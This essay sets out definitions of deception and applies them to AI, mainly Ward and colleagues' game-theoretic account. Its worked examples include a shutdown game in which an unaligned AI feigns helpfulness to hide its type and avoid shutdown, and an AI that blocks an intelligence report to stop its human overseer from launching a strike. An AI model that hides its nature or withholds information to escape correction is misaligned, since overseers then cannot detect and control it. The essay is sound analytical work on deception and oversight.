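# Concealing what one does not know, and whether it is deception

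## The question and the terms it needs

A deceiver usually knows something that the victim ends up wrong about. But a person can also keep someone else from learning a fact that he does not know himself. Suppose a courier hands a warehouse clerk a sealed report for the manager, with the results of a survey of the warehouse floor. The clerk does not open it and does not know whether the floor is sound. He does know that a bad result would make the manager close the warehouse for a week, and that he would lose a week's pay, so he shreds the envelope. The manager never learns that a report arrived, and she keeps the warehouse open. Has the clerk deceived her?

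There is reason to call this deception, because the clerk has arranged for the manager to run the warehouse on less information than she was about to get. But he has told her nothing false, and he isn't hiding anything he knows about the floor, since he knows no more about it than she does. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) raise this question about artificial agents in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They propose a definition of deception that is broader than most older ones and includes denying someone information that one does not have.

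The signaller is the agent whose conduct may or may not let another agent learn a fact. The target is the agent who would act on the fact if it learned it. The clerk counts as a signaller even though he sends nothing.

His story also combines three circumstances that can vary separately. The first is what the signaller knows. If the clerk had steamed the envelope open, read that the floor was about to give way and then shredded the report, the case would look much more like ordinary deception. The second is whether the signaller could have let the target learn the fact. This clerk only had to walk down the corridor, but if the courier had lost the report on the way, the manager would be just as ignorant and the clerk would have had no part in it. The third is what the target ends up believing. If the survey found the floor unsound, a manager who has always thought it sound has a false belief,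 while a manager who has never thought about it has no belief either way. If the survey found nothing wrong, the trusting manager was right, although the clerk did the same thing for the same reason.

### Lying, deceiving, withholding, concealing

Lying is the easiest of these to set aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A nod or a smoke signal can be a statement, and so can silence if the parties have a convention about what it means. A Californian court, for example, found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for staying silent and not raising his hand in response to questions. The clerk's silence has no agreed meaning, so he makes no statement and does not lie.

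According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without stating anything, as when a householder deceives a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday. An attempt to deceive counts as deception only if the other person ends up with a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it.

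The clerk fits this badly. He acts intentionally, but he intends to keep the manager from reading the report, not to make her believe something false. He gives her no new belief. If she already trusted the floor, she goes on trusting it, and whether she is mistaken depends on a survey he hasn't read. Since he has no view about the floor, he cannot know or believe that her view is false.

Philosophers have loosened several of these requirements. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Thomas Carson considered an example that goes back to Bas van Fraassen, in which Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. If this is deception, a deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true, rather than believe that it is false. Carson also allowed that one can deceive people by causing them to keep a false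 belief they already hold.

A charge of deception against a clerk with a trusting manager would need both allowances, so the exact wording matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Carson's "persist in believing" version as requiring the deceiver to know or believe that the belief is false. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, cites the same page of Carson's book for a version that requires only that the deceiver not believe it to be true. The clerk's ignorance therefore rules out deception under the first wording but not the second. Both versions still require a false belief in the target and an intention to cause it.

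The intention requirement is the hardest to overturn. Cohen adopts it as the view of "the vast majority of thinkers". Dissenters such as Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that people can deceive by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. On the dissenting view she has deceived him, while those who require intention say she has only misled him.

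The remaining words describe what happens to information, not what anyone believes. Withholding information means not passing it on, while concealing it means acting to stop someone from getting it. A clerk who leaves the envelope in his tray and says nothing withholds the report, and a clerk who shreds it conceals the report. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson's book defines withholding, concealing and keeping someone in the dark separately from deception. *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark* (2020) treats keeping someone in the dark as a concept that needs its own analysis.

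### Truthfulness and honesty

The traditional definition depends on what the deceiver believes. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued for judging AI systems by a standard that does not depend on the system's beliefs. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. Owain Evans elsewhere gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat and can honestly say so.

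Truthfulness and honesty are distinct in people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to send his interrogators to the wrong place by telling them that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement is dishonest but true. Someone who sincerely reports that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when it has none, makes an honest statement that is false.

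A speaker who says what he disbelieves will not keep telling the truth by accident, as Ibbieta did, which is presumably why Evans and colleagues think that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. They prefer truthfulness mainly because one can check it against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry about a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. They also describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what other staff know to be untrue. No individual has said anything she disbelieves, yet the company could clearly have avoided the falsehood. Complex networks of AI systems might also state avoidable falsehoods if the system that makes the statements lacks knowledge held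 elsewhere in the network.

In practice, people still confuse honesty with accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that developers often treat truthfulness tests as honesty tests, although the tests mostly measure how accurate a model's beliefs are.

The standard that Evans and colleagues propose covers only statements, so it nearly always allows silence. They point out that a system with no beliefs and no statements meets it trivially. They also describe a broader kind of truthfulness, which includes being informative and not misleading people with true statements, but they set it aside as too vague to enforce. The clerk says nothing, so he passes the narrow tests for both truthfulness and honesty. Ward and colleagues borrow the distinction between truthfulness and honesty but widen it from stating to signalling. In their usage, an honest agent accurately signals its beliefs, which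 they equate with its observations, and a truthful agent accurately signals the facts. On this usage, it makes sense to ask whether someone who stays silent, or destroys an envelope, has been truthful.

### Definitions that leave minds out

A functional definition of deception describes what the parties do and what results, without mentioning mental states. Biologists need such definitions to discuss deceptive signals in animals without first settling what animals intend. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal communication. On this account, a signal is deceptive if a receiver registers something from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller, the response would be appropriate if the signal meant that some condition X held, and X does not hold.

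The benefit clause separates deception from error. Kenton and colleagues class a false signal from an AI system as a mistake if the system gains nothing by it. White lies do count as deception, because the definition does not require harm to the receiver. Kenton and colleagues made one change to the biologists' version, adding that what the receiver registers may include the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left withholding out, arguing that people mostly apply the idea to cooperative situations, which researchers who study animal signalling do not generally expect to find. People do want AI systems to cooperate, so it matters more when one withholds a signal.

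A definition of deception can leave out the signaller's intentions and still depend on the target's state of mind. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* holds that behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends to, and misleading means causing a false belief or a less accurate degree of confidence. Similarly, the survey *AI Deception* (2023) does not require that a system have the goal of producing false beliefs, but it does require that the system systematically cause them.

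A functional definition can also require access to the truth. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, wanted to avoid attributing intent to language models. They had 18 models play simple two-player games in which the model could send the other player a free-text message, and looked for cases where the model announced one action and took another. They counted this as deception if the misreport helped the model towards the goal in its instructions. Every model misreported its action under at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when doing so benefited them. This result did not require looking inside the models, but the definition also requires that the message contradict a truth available to the model from its training data or its context. The models in these games had that access, since they were reporting their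 own moves. The clerk held the envelope but did not know what was in it, and it is not obvious whether that counts as access.

### Decisions, priors and equilibria

Ward and colleagues define deception by how agents behave, and they describe that behaviour in terms from game theory. A small invented example covers the terms.

A commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and a street vendor decides whether to stock umbrellas. Rain has a probability of 0.3. That number is the prior, the probability an agent assigns to a fact before any signal about it arrives. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance the commuter counts as a loss of 2. If she leaves hers at home and it rains, she loses 5 by buying one from the vendor, or 10 by getting soaked if he has none. Stocking umbrellas costs the vendor 1, and a sale brings him 5.

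A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does given what it has observed. Neither party has seen a forecast, so the policies here are simple, such as "never carry" or "always stock". A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other agents do. If the vendor stocks umbrellas, leaving hers at home costs the commuter 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, while carrying it always costs 2, so her best response is never to carry. If she never carries, the vendor earns 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 on average by stocking and nothing by not stocking, so his best response is to stock. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, which is a set of policies that are each a best response to the others.

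The game has another equilibrium. If the commuter always carries an umbrella, the vendor does best not to stock any, and if he stocks none, she does best to carry one, since going without would mean an average loss of 3. Many games have several equilibria, so a claim about an agent's incentives has to specify the equilibrium.

If the commuter now gets a perfectly reliable forecast, and the vendor goes on stocking as before, she can carry an umbrella only on wet days, which she could not do earlier. Her average cost falls from 1.5 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and her behaviour changes on three days in ten. Comparing the two cases shows what the forecast was worth to her and which decisions she made differently for lack of it, without any theory of what goes on in her head.

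### Why leave beliefs out

Ward and colleagues at Imperial College London presented their paper at an AI safety workshop in Vienna in July 2022. They were concerned with systems that might learn to deceive because deception serves the systems' objectives. In one of their examples, an AI system can stop an intelligence report from reaching a human decision-maker but has not read the report, which puts it in the clerk's position. The general pattern, called revealing or denying, is that one agent causes another to find out, or not to find out, something the first does not know. Ward and colleagues took it from Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal, who had described games with this pattern.

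They had two reasons for wanting a definition without beliefs. First, people disagree about whether artificial agents have beliefs or intentions at all, and a definition that needs them cannot be applied until that is settled. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) supports this worry, reporting that the beliefs of language models are less stable than those of people or animals, because a change of context easily alters them and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Second, the games that Ward and colleagues use contain facts, decisions and payoffs but no separate entry for what a player believes, so belief can only appear through its effect on what players do.

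Their definition ties deception to a failure to signal the truth, which they detect by comparing what the target does with what it would have done if it had observed the fact. They argue that such a general definition is useful for safety because a guarantee that a system is not deceptive in this wide sense rules out many kinds of deception at once. They accept that it describes what an agent is doing less precisely, and that many philosophers would object that deceit has to be intentional.

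## A system that hides its own type: the truthfulness criterion

The clerk with the sealed report is a hard case for any definition of deception. Ward and colleagues build their definition on a much easier case, in which the signaller knows the fact and has a strong reason to hide it. They adapted this case from a game by the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, and call it the shutdown game.

### The shutdown game

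In one example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned, meaning it shares the preferences of the human who oversees it, or unaligned. Only the AI knows which it is. It chooses whether to help, and the human sees its choice before deciding whether to shut it down. The AI's type, V, is 1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is unaligned. The AI is the signaller, and its decision, D_S, is 1 to help and −1 to refuse. The human is the target, and her decision, D_T, is 1 to leave the AI on and −1 to shut it down. The AI's utility is V·D_S + 10·D_T and the human's is V·D_T.

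An aligned AI gains 1 by helping, an unaligned AI gains 1 by refusing, and both value staying on ten times as much. The human cares only about keeping aligned AIs on and unaligned ones off. Suppose she follows the obvious policy of shutting down any AI that refuses to help.

| The AI's type | What it does | What the human does | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Helps | Leaves it on | 11 | 1 |
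| Aligned | Refuses | Shuts it down | −11 | −1 |
| Unaligned | Helps | Leaves it on | 9 | −1 |
| Unaligned | Refuses | Shuts it down | −9 | 1 |

An unaligned AI that acts on its own preferences reveals its type and gets −9, whereas it gets 9 if it helps. An aligned AI prefers to help anyway. The AI's best response is therefore always to help, which gives it 10 on average, compared with 1 if it helps only when aligned. The human then sees only helpful systems and never shuts one down. This is the right choice half the time, so she gets 0 on average, whereas she would get 1 every time if she could see the AI's type.

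Her policy is also a best response. Since every AI helps, she learns nothing about an AI's type from its help. With even odds that it is aligned, her expected payoff is 0 whether she leaves it on or shuts it down. (If 60 per cent of systems were aligned, she would strictly prefer to leave it on, with an expected payoff of 0.2, and the rest of the analysis would be the same.) The two policies therefore form an equilibrium, and everything below refers to this one unless otherwise stated.

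The AI hides its type because staying on matters more to it than helping does. If its utility function gave staying on a weight of 0.5 instead of 10, an unaligned AI would get 0.5 by refusing to help and letting the human shut it down, and −0.5 by helping and staying on. It would therefore refuse, and the human would learn its type from its behaviour.

### From influence to deception

The definition starts from influence. At an equilibrium, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if the variable would have come out differently had the agent played some policy that is not a best response. With two players, call the equilibrium policies π_S and π_T. The signaller has an incentive to influence D_T if it has some policy σ, which is not a best response to π_T, such that

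D_T(σ, τ) ≠ D_T(π_S, π_T) for every policy τ of the target's that is a best response to σ.

The sign ≠ means that the two actions differ with some positive probability. They don't have to differ every time.

In the shutdown game, σ can be the policy of helping only when aligned. This policy is not a best response, because it earns the AI an average of 1 instead of 10. The human's only best response to σ is to shut down the systems that refuse, which are half of them under this policy. At the equilibrium she shuts down none, so her action differs and the AI has an incentive to influence it.

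"Incentive" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. The definition compares what the AI does with an alternative that would have been worse for the AI, and tests whether the human's action changes. The AI does not have to gain from that change. It does gain in the shutdown game, but not in another of Ward and colleagues' examples.

A bribe or a locked door can influence people without deceiving them. To isolate influence that works through information, Ward and colleagues use a method from the analysis of single decision-makers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) tested whether a fact is worth knowing by changing the decision problem so that the decision-maker observes the fact, then checking whether the best achievable utility increases. In one of their examples, a model that predicts students' university grades benefits from observing which high school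 a student attended, but not from observing the student's gender, which has no bearing on grades in that example. By the same test, the type has a value of 1 to the human in the shutdown game.

Ward and colleagues put the device to a different use. Call the original game G, and call G⁺ the same game with one change, that the target observes V before deciding. The signaller has an incentive to signal V if

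- it has an incentive to influence D_T at the given equilibrium of G, and
- it has no incentive to influence D_T at any equilibrium of G⁺.

If the AI's influence on the target disappears once the target can see the fact, that influence must have worked by affecting what the target could tell about the fact. In the shutdown game, a human who sees the AI's type leaves it on if it is aligned and shuts it down if it is unaligned, however it behaves. So D_T = V, and the AI's behaviour no longer influences her decision. The AI therefore has an incentive to signal its type.

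That is an odd way to describe an AI that is trying to signal nothing. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the definition also covers an incentive not to signal some information. The phrase is best read as meaning that the AI's behaviour matters to the human because she could learn something about V from it.

The requirement that all the influence disappear is strict enough to leave a gap in the definition. Suppose the AI could also offer the human a gift, which she receives only if she leaves it on. The gift is worth 3 to her and lowers the AI's own payoff by 4. In the original game the AI would never offer it, because helping already keeps it on and lowers its payoff by less. But if she could see its type, an unaligned AI would offer the gift, and she would accept (leaving it on would bring her −1 + 3 = 2, and shutting it down only 1). The AI can therefore still influence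 her in G⁺, so by the definition it has no signalling incentive and no incentive to deceive her, even though it behaves in the original game exactly as it did before the gift was an option. Ward and colleagues concede that when an action both signals and influences in some other way, they see no clear way to separate the two without modelling beliefs explicitly, which they set out to avoid.

The last step compares what the target does with what it would have done had it seen the fact. The signaller has an incentive to deceive the target about V if it has an incentive to signal V and

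D_T(π_S, π_T) ≠ D_T⁺(π_S, τ) for every τ that is a best response to π_S in G⁺,

where D_T⁺ is the target's action in G⁺. The signaller's policy stays fixed in this comparison, just as the umbrella vendor went on stocking umbrellas when the commuter got her forecast. In the shutdown game the AI goes on helping. The human leaves every AI on when she can't see the type, and would shut down the unaligned half if she could. The two actions differ half the time, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her about its type.

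This verdict applies to the policy, not to any single occasion. When the AI is aligned, its help is sincere and the human is right to leave it on, but both types follow the same policy, "always help", and the comparison covers both. The functional definition in *Alignment of Language Agents*, which Ward and colleagues name as their inspiration, applies case by case. It requires the target's response to be appropriate to something that is not true, and only the unaligned AI's help would meet that condition.

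The human also may not believe anything false. Her best response is to the policy the AI actually follows, so she acts as if she knows that every AI helps and that help proves nothing. She still gives the AI even odds of being aligned, which is correct on her evidence, but she lacks the information to do better. Anyone who thinks deception requires a false belief needs a further argument to show that she has one, even in this *easy* case, where the AI knows the truth and hides it to save itself.

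### Truthful policies

Ward and colleagues then restate the definition in terms of truth. A policy π_S truthfully signals V if the target always acts as though it had observed V, however the other players best respond. With two players, this means that for every best response τ to π_S in G there is a best response τ⁺ to π_S in G⁺ such that

D_T(π_S, τ) = D_T⁺(π_S, τ⁺).

The policy of helping only when aligned is truthful. The human's only best response is to shut down the systems that refuse, so she keeps exactly the same systems running as she would if she could see their types. The policy of always helping is not truthful, because no response to it lets her tell the two types apart.

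The opposite policy, refusing when aligned and helping when unaligned, is also truthful. A human who best responds to it shuts down the helpful systems and leaves the others on, so again D_T = V. A policy counts as truthful here because of how much the target can work out from it, whatever its signals conventionally mean. This is quite different from everyday truthfulness and from the standard Evans and colleagues proposed for AI systems, under which a system that regularly stated falsehoods would fail even if its listeners had learned to reverse everything it stated. The definition also relies heavily on the human best responding, since a real overseer who met this reversed policy for the first time would leave the unaligned systems on.

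Evans and colleagues' standard nearly always permits silence, but silence usually fails this test because it seldom leads the target to act as it would have if it had seen the fact.

### What follows from the definition

A signaller cannot have an incentive to deceive someone about a fact that person already observes. If the human sees V at every decision she makes, adding an observation of V changes nothing, so G⁺ is the same game as G. A signalling incentive would require the AI to have influence over her in G but not in G⁺, which is impossible if the two games are identical. Without a signalling incentive, there is no deception incentive.

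A truthful policy at an equilibrium also rules out an incentive to deceive, for any number of players. If, under every pattern of best responses, the target acts as it would have acted had it seen V, then it also does so at the equilibrium, and there is no difference in the comparison that defines deception.

The converse is harder to prove. With two players, if the signaller has a signalling incentive, then it has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. Truthfulness covers every best response the target might make, while the deception incentive depends only on the response the target makes at the equilibrium. It might therefore seem that a policy could get the truth across at the equilibrium but not under another best response, which would make it neither truthful nor deceptive.

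With two players, whether the AI's policy is truthful does not depend on which best response the human plays. Suppose that at the equilibrium she acts just as she would have acted on seeing V. Then, given the AI's policy, her utility is already as high as seeing V could make it. Any other best response to the same policy gives her the same utility, so it would still be a best response if she could see V. The AI's policy therefore passes the test for truthfulness under all of her best responses. This lets Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive, for two players, as a signalling incentive combined with a policy that is not truthful, which ties deception to a failure to signal the truth.

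The argument fails with three players, because someone other than the target can also respond in more than one way. Suppose the AI shows its type to an auditor, who can pass the finding on to the human or keep it, and who gains nothing either way. At an equilibrium where the auditor passes it on, the human acts as though she had seen the type, so the AI has no incentive to deceive her. But keeping the finding would have been an equally good response for the auditor, and the human would then not have known the type. The AI's policy is not truthful, since the human learns the type only if the auditor passes it on. The original definition and the restatement therefore give different answers here.

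Ward and colleagues also prove that truthfulness is best for the target when two conditions hold. The first is that observing V does not in itself affect the human's utility. Observing V then cannot leave her worse off while everyone else's policy stays the same, because she could ignore it and act as before. The second is that the signaller affects her utility only by affecting what she does. A truthful policy then gives her as much utility as any policy can, because it leads her to act as she would if she had observed V. In the shutdown game, truthfulness raises her utility from 0 to 1.

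The condition matters because it leaves a fairly natural worry outside the theorem: an unaligned system that does useful work in order to pass as aligned. Suppose that each act of help is worth 3 to the human, whatever she then decides about shutdown. An AI that always helps gives her 3 from the help and 0 on average from her decisions. An AI that helps only when aligned gives her 1.5 from the help and 1 from her decisions, or 2.5 in total. She is better off with the AI that always helps, even though it hides its type. By the definition, that AI still has an incentive to deceive her, because its help doesn't change which systems she would want to shut down.

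(Ward and colleagues write the condition as a statement about conditional probabilities, but they check it by looking for causal routes from the AI's action to the human's utility that bypass her decision. The causal reading is the one they need. When the AI helps only if aligned, its action can be correlated with the human's utility even with her decision held constant, simply because both depend on the type.)

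### The diamond in the vault

The AI in the shutdown game gains from keeping the human ignorant. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, the AI has nothing to gain from this. The example adapts a scenario from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the original, an AI runs security for the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted result looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model would in some sense know this, and the problem is to get it to report what it knows.

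Part of that problem is translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the AI might track what is at each point in space. Ward and colleagues build their version on this mismatch. The diamond has an even chance of being in the vault, and the AI can see whether it is there. The AI can state the answer plainly, or give a more accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. It gets 1 for the more accurate prediction and 0 otherwise. The human says whether the diamond is there, and gets 1 for being right.

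At every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates, the human learns nothing from them, and she is right half the time. If the AI stated the answer plainly, she would be right every time, though this would not be a best response for the AI. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence her answer. If she could see the diamond for herself, the AI's choice would make no difference, so the AI has a signalling incentive. She would also answer differently if she could see the diamond, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her.

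Yet what she believes makes no difference to the AI, because its utility has no term for her answer. This is deception as a side effect of pursuing accuracy, and most of the other functional definitions would not count it. *Alignment of Language Agents* requires the target's response to benefit the signaller, and the human's answer does not benefit the AI. The survey *AI Deception* describes a semantic kind of deception, in which an agent issues a false proposition, but the coordinates are correct. The AI in the original SmartVault is arguably less innocent than the one in the adaptation, since it selects plans because they will look good to people, and fooling the camera is one way to achieve that.

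Everitt and colleagues' concept of an instrumental control incentive separates the two examples. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can raise its own utility by influencing that variable, as when a system that recommends posts gets more clicks by changing its users' opinions. The AI in the shutdown game has an instrumental control incentive over the human's decision, which is worth 10 to it in either direction, but the AI in the vault does not. Ward and colleagues suggest that this incentive might distinguish intentional from unintentional deception, but they do not include the distinction in their definition. They added intention and belief a year later, in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023).

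The human ends up as ignorant as she would be with a system that wanted her ignorant, so a guarantee against deception in the wide sense has to cover both systems.​

### When failing to signal the truth is not enough

*Alignment of Language Agents* considers an even broader definition, under which every unreliable signal is deceptive. The paper calls a signal reliable if the signal is consistently correlated with some attribute of the signaller or its surroundings, and if receivers benefit from information about that attribute. Kenton and colleagues rejected this definition as too broad to be useful, since it would count as deceptive statements that are informative but neither help nor harm anyone.

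The signalling incentive keeps Ward and colleagues' definition narrower than this. Suppose the human in the shutdown game cannot see what the AI does. She is as ignorant of its type as before, so none of the AI's policies is truthful. But the AI cannot influence her decision, so it has no incentive to signal or deceive. The same is true of the clerk if the courier loses the report.

If the AI in the vault example gets a utility of 1 whatever it says, it may still give coordinates out of habit, and the human still learns nothing. But every policy is now a best response for the AI, and an influence incentive requires some policy that is not one. The AI therefore has no incentive to influence, signal or deceive, although its words and their effect on the human are the same as before. This result is less comfortable than the earlier one, but it also confirms that failing to signal the truth is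 not enough to make a system deceptive. The system must also have an incentive to signal, which depends on its utility as well as on what the target can learn from it.

None of these conditions is about what the signaller knows. In the shutdown game, the AI's knowledge of its own type matters only because the AI needs it to follow the policy that reveals its influence, which is to help only when aligned. Suppose instead that the AI did not know its type but could choose whether to let the human see a test result that would reveal it. Its choice could still affect her decision through the same fact, and the definition would apply in the same way. The definition therefore also covers a system that blocks a report it has not read.

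Evans and colleagues' standard penalises only what they call negligent falsehoods, which are statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. What was feasible depends partly on the information the system had. They think it would be unfair to penalise a system for a false statement if everything pointed towards it being true when the system made it. Ward and colleagues' definition makes no such allowance for ignorance, so a signaller can fail to signal a fact truthfully even if it was never in a position to state it.

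## A report blocked by a system that has not read it

Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to an AI in the clerk's position, with much more at stake. The AI and a human jointly run part of a nuclear command system. They receive a secret intelligence report that predicts whether another country is about to launch a nuclear attack. The AI cannot read the report, but it can deliver it to the human or block it. The human then decides whether to launch her own strike. She wants to launch if an attack is coming and to hold fire if it isn't. The AI's training has left it preferring that she never launch, whatever the report predicts.

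Let V be 1 if the report predicts an attack and −1 if it gives the all-clear. The game treats the report as accurate, so V also stands for whether an attack is coming. The AI's decision, D_S, is 1 if it delivers the report and 0 if it blocks it. The human receives X = V·D_S, which is 1 (an attack), −1 (the all-clear) or 0 (nothing). Her decision, D_T, is 1 if she launches and −1 if she holds fire. The AI's utility is −D_T and hers is V·D_T.

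(Ward and colleagues list only 1 and −1 as values of X, but their formula gives 0 for a blocked report. The third value matters, because if a blocked report reached the human as −1, she couldn't tell it from an all-clear.)

| What the report predicts | What the human does | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Launches | −1 | 1 |
| Attack | Holds fire | 1 | −1 |
| No attack | Launches | −1 | −1 |
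| No attack | Holds fire | 1 | 1 |

The two disagree only when an attack is coming. Otherwise, both want her to hold fire, so the AI has a reason to let some reports through.

### Four reasons to care about a decision

The structure of this game comes from *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007), which examines what has to be true of a game for an agent to care which action it takes. Pfeffer and Gal represented games as diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what and what each agent can observe before it decides. They assumed that agents don't vary their actions according to information that has no bearing on their own utility. They showed that, under this assumption, four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision.

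*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) briefly defines all four reasoning patterns. In direct effect, an agent's action changes its own utility without relying on anyone else's decision, as when the umbrella vendor pays to stock umbrellas. In manipulation, an agent gets another agent to act differently by changing what that agent stands to gain. An employer who offers a bonus for finishing early is manipulating her staff in this sense, although she hides nothing. In signalling, an agent has information that matters to another agent and can choose an action that conveys it, like the AI in the shutdown game. In revealing/denying, an agent controls whether another agent gets some information, which it need not have itself.

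The arrows show how signalling differs from revealing/denying. In the shutdown game, an arrow runs from the AI's type to its decision, because the AI observes its type before it acts. Its behaviour can therefore vary with its type, and the human can infer the type from the behaviour. In the report game, no arrow runs from V to D_S, so V cannot affect the AI's decision. V and D_S both have arrows into X, so the decision affects how much the human can learn about V from X.

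*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) describes an algorithm that relies on this difference. To detect signalling, it looks for something that influences an agent's decision and also bears on the other agent's utility. To detect revealing/denying, it looks for a path that leaves the decision and meets another arrow at a shared effect, as the paths from D_S and V meet at X.

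One of their own examples of revealing/denying involves no secret document. A principal hires the same agent for two tasks without knowing whether the agent is a good or a bad type. If she offers a very high price for the first task, both types may do best to work hard, and she learns little about which type she has hired. A more moderate offer risks a poor first job, but the two types may then behave differently, and she can use what she learns to set the second price. Her first offer therefore affects how much she will find out about something she doesn't yet know. Similarly, in the shutdown game, both types of AI help because staying on is worth so much to them.

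Pfeffer and Gal also showed that wherever one of the four patterns is present, the agent cares about its decision for some probabilities and payoffs, though not necessarily for all. The pattern does not determine which action the agent will prefer. In the report game, the AI blocks at some priors and delivers at others, even though the diagram is the same.

### When the AI delivers and when it blocks

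Let p be the prior probability of an attack, which both players know. If no report arrives, the human must decide from p alone. Launching then gives her p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and holding fire gives her 1 − 2p, so she launches if p is above 0.5 and holds fire if it is below. If the report does arrive, she acts on it.

The AI cannot deliver the reports it likes and block the others, because it doesn't know which are which. It can only compare the average outcome of delivering with the average outcome of blocking.

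| Prior | The AI's choice | What the human does | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Blocks | Never launches | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Delivers | Launches if an attack is coming | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Blocks | Always launches | −1 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | Delivers | Launches if an attack is coming | −0.4 | 1 |

At a prior of 0.3, the human would hold fire without the report. The report can only make things worse from the AI's point of view, so the AI blocks it. At a prior of 0.7, she would launch without the report. The report can then only help, since it has a 30 per cent chance of stopping her, so the AI delivers it.

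The clerk would reason the same way. He shredded the survey because the manager was going to keep the warehouse open. If she had already decided to close it as a precaution, he would have rushed the survey to her, still unopened, hoping it would show that the floor was sound.

At exactly 0.5, a human who gets no report does equally well by launching or holding fire. Ward and colleagues say that the AI is then indifferent between delivering and blocking, but this holds only if she launches half the time without a report. The AI does better by blocking if she would hold fire and by delivering if she would launch.

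Their claim that the AI blocks at *every* Nash equilibrium when p is below 0.5 has a more serious gap. Suppose that p is 0.3 and the human's policy is to launch whenever no report reaches her. The AI then delivers every report, because blocking would guarantee a launch. Since a report always arrives, the human never has to carry out her threat, so it doesn't lower her payoff. Neither of them can do better by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the AI delivers.

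Her threat in this equilibrium is not believable. If the AI did block a report, the probability of an attack would still be 0.3, and launching would go against her own interest. Game theorists have stricter notions of equilibrium that exclude such threats. Ward and colleagues mention them as future work, but their example already needs one. The analysis below therefore assumes that the human would act in her own interest whatever report she received, or if she received none, even in situations that never arise at the equilibrium.

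### The verdict at each prior

At a prior of 0.3, the AI blocks every report and the human never launches. If the AI delivered the reports, it would do worse, and she would launch whenever an attack was coming. Her action would then be different 30 per cent of the time, so the AI has an incentive to influence it. If she could see V for herself, she would launch exactly when an attack was coming, whatever the AI did with the report. The AI would then have no influence on her action, so it has an incentive to signal V. It also has an incentive to deceive her about V, because she never launches now but would launch 30 per cent of the time if she could see V.

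At 0.7 the AI delivers every report. Blocking them would be worse for it and would lead the human to launch every time, so the AI again has an incentive to influence her decision, and that influence would vanish if she could see V. But she already launches exactly when an attack is coming, so seeing V would not change her decisions. The AI's policy is therefore truthful, and it has no incentive to deceive her.

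The AI knows nothing about the report's contents in either case, so by this definition it can truthfully signal a fact it has never learned.

The AI's preferences are also the same in both cases. It delivers the report at 0.7 and blocks it at 0.3 to prevent a launch. Someone who tested this AI only in simulated crises, where an attack was likely, would see it deliver every report and might conclude that it could be trusted with them. But it would start blocking reports once an attack became unlikely.

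The verdict does not depend on the size of the harm. When the prior p is below 0.5, blocking leaves the human worse off by 2p on average and the AI better off by the same amount, which is 0.6 when p is 0.3. If p is 0.01, she loses only 0.02 on average and acts differently from an informed person in one case in a hundred. The AI still has an incentive to deceive her, because any difference in her actions is enough.

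Under the case-by-case definition in *Alignment of Language Agents*, the AI would arguably deceive her only on the 30 per cent of occasions when an attack is coming, because holding fire is appropriate when none is.

### If the AI reads the report first

Ward and colleagues don't consider an AI that can read the report, but their game extends easily to one. The only change is to add an arrow from V to D_S, so the AI sees the report's prediction before it decides whether to deliver the report. It still can't alter the report. The game now contains the signalling pattern as well as revealing/denying.

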